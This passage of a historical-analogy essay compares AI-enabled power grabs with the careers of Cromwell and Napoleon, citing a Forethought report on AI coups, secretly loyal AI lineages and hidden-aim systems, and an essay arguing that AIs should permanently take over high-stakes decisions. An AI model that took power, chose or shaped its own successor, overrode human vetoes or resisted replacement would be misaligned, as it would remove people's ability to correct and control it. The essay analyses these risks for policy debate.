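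The steps in Cromwell's and Napoleon's careers would differ between the two versions. Forethought's report argues that a ruler with AI forces might need few human supporters, and that much would depend on whether those forces refused illegal orders. It does not mention Cromwell or Napoleon, and the rest of the table is inference.

| Step | AI in the general's place | AI in the army's place |
|---|---|---|
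| Dismissing the guardian | Possible only while someone else can switch it off or retrain it | Easier than in 1647, since machines have no back pay to demand, but only for whoever controls them |
| Taking power | Unnecessary if the state has already given it control | May need few human supporters |
| Written limits | Depend on how it interprets its goals | Depend on whether the machines refuse illegal orders |
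| The argument for an heir | Becomes an argument over who builds the next model | Unchanged, because the ruler will still die |
| The offer of a crown | Adds little, since its control does not rest on a title | May still help the ruler win over the public |
| The succession | A new model can inherit its predecessor's abilities | The heir may inherit forces that obey him, which Richard Cromwell did not |

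Forethought's report warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems whose real aims were hidden from them, and rule only until those systems took power for themselves. Sieyès made a comparable mistake in 1799, when he recruited Napoleon to carry out his plans and soon ended up working for him.

### Replacement instead of heredity

Napoleon's best argument for heredity was that power held for life ends when the ruler dies and leaves a gap. An AI has no natural lifespan. It can run as long as someone maintains the computers, and a copy stored elsewhere can survive an attack on any one machine, so assassins would have much less chance of ending its rule. But death ended Cromwell's rule less than five years after he became Protector, and an AI guardian's rule would have no such limit.

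Developers replace their models with better ones, so the argument for an heir could return in a new form. Replacing an AI that defends a country might leave the country exposed for a time, and an unfamiliar successor might have different goals. Someone could conclude that the current AI should build the next one, or at least approve it. As in 1804, these risks are a good reason to have a tested successor ready, but they do not show that the incumbent should choose it.

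According to Forethought's report, if a company's AI systems were secretly loyal to one of its leaders and built the next generation of systems, they could pass on that loyalty, and each later generation could do the same. To prevent this, the report recommends that independent auditors examine the models and that separate teams of people control different stages of development.

A line of AI models could last longer than a new human dynasty. Richard Cromwell could not inherit his father's victories, but a successor model could receive all of its predecessor's knowledge and goals. Officials who had already seen copies of the successor at work would also have less reason to wait to see whether it could cope.

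### When nobody can refuse

Cromwell's officers could stop him from becoming king because he needed them. Forethought's report calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and warns that automated forces could remove that check. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when governments may deploy automated forces quickly and with little scrutiny.

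Davidson explains in *46*, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, why seizing power has required so much cooperation. Drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh, he argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when they come to expect other soldiers to accept it. The new rulers then need officials and workers to keep the country running. A military government in Ghana became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs.

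Davidson suggests that a plotter with the loyalty of a tenth of the forces could succeed if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The French deputies' own guard stood aside in this way in September 1797. Programming military AI to stand aside when in doubt would therefore not be neutral.

Forethought's report recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy these systems from several independent developers. Using several developers might restore some of the variety among Cromwell's commanders. Fleetwood, Lambert and Desborough each had their own reasons to object, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse.

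The report also recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but says it is unclear what they should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. The French army faced this problem in 1797, when even a perfectly law-abiding force would have had to choose between the directors and the legislature.

Anthropic has tried to make its models capable of refusing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, lists an illegitimate takeover of the world by any group of people, including Anthropic's employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the document's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even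 if Anthropic asks.

The comparison is a good one, but the company that wants Claude to refuse its improper requests can also retrain Claude. Cromwell could dismiss an officer who disagreed with him but could not change the man's conscience. A model's refusal would be a more reliable check if no small group could alter the model without others noticing.

An AI entrusted with defense could also become a danger itself if it considered itself entitled to act against rulers it judged illegitimate. The New Model Army decided for itself whose orders deserved obedience, and in 1648 it purged Parliament. In 1657 its officers only threatened to withdraw their service, and an AI trained to withhold its help would resemble them.

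### The case for handing over for good

Goertzel wanted a temporary guardian, but Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually take over most high-stakes decisions permanently. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought but gives only his own views in it.

He gives three main reasons. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their builders can aim for virtue, while humans evolved without any such aim. They could also be far more intelligent, and they could act quickly enough to deal with very rapid technological change. He does not think AI advice to humans would be enough, since people have a long record of serious moral errors and tend to ignore advice they dislike. He compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion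 Magnus Carlsen.

He also sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They should be good at moral philosophy and have stable preferences, but still change their minds for good reasons. They should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

Most people today would say that Cromwell was right, and his council wrong, about readmitting Jews to England in 1655. But he had also overridden Lambert's objections to the West Indies expedition, which helped to bring on an expensive war. Even a beginner can see that Magnus Carlsen plays better chess, because the rules settle who wins. Englishmen in 1655 did not agree on which of Cromwell's decisions was the mistake, and people testing an AI's moral judgement would face the same disagreement.

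Bentham's Bulldog accepts that companies or governments might build AIs to serve their own interests. He suggests an international project to build the AIs that will govern, or a rule that leading models from different developers must all agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. Such a rule would be a stronger check than the English council if the models were independent. Cromwell's councillors owed their places to the same small group that had made him Protector, and models trained on similar data might make the same errors without colluding.

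He is less worried than most people about giving up control irreversibly. He argues that humans have also preserved harmful institutions for very long periods, so leaving them in charge is not obviously the cautious choice. Still, he thinks an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. On Forethought's podcast, he and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether humans should keep the option of reversing it or "tie ourselves to the mast".

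A legal right to take back control is useful only to people who can enforce it. In 1802 the French Senate had the law on its side but no troops, and it deposed Napoleon only in 1814, when foreign armies held Paris. Humans who kept the right to call a convention but had no forces of their own would be in the same position as the Senate in 1802. If they kept forces strong enough to overrule the AIs, they would still have to make sure those forces obeyed them.
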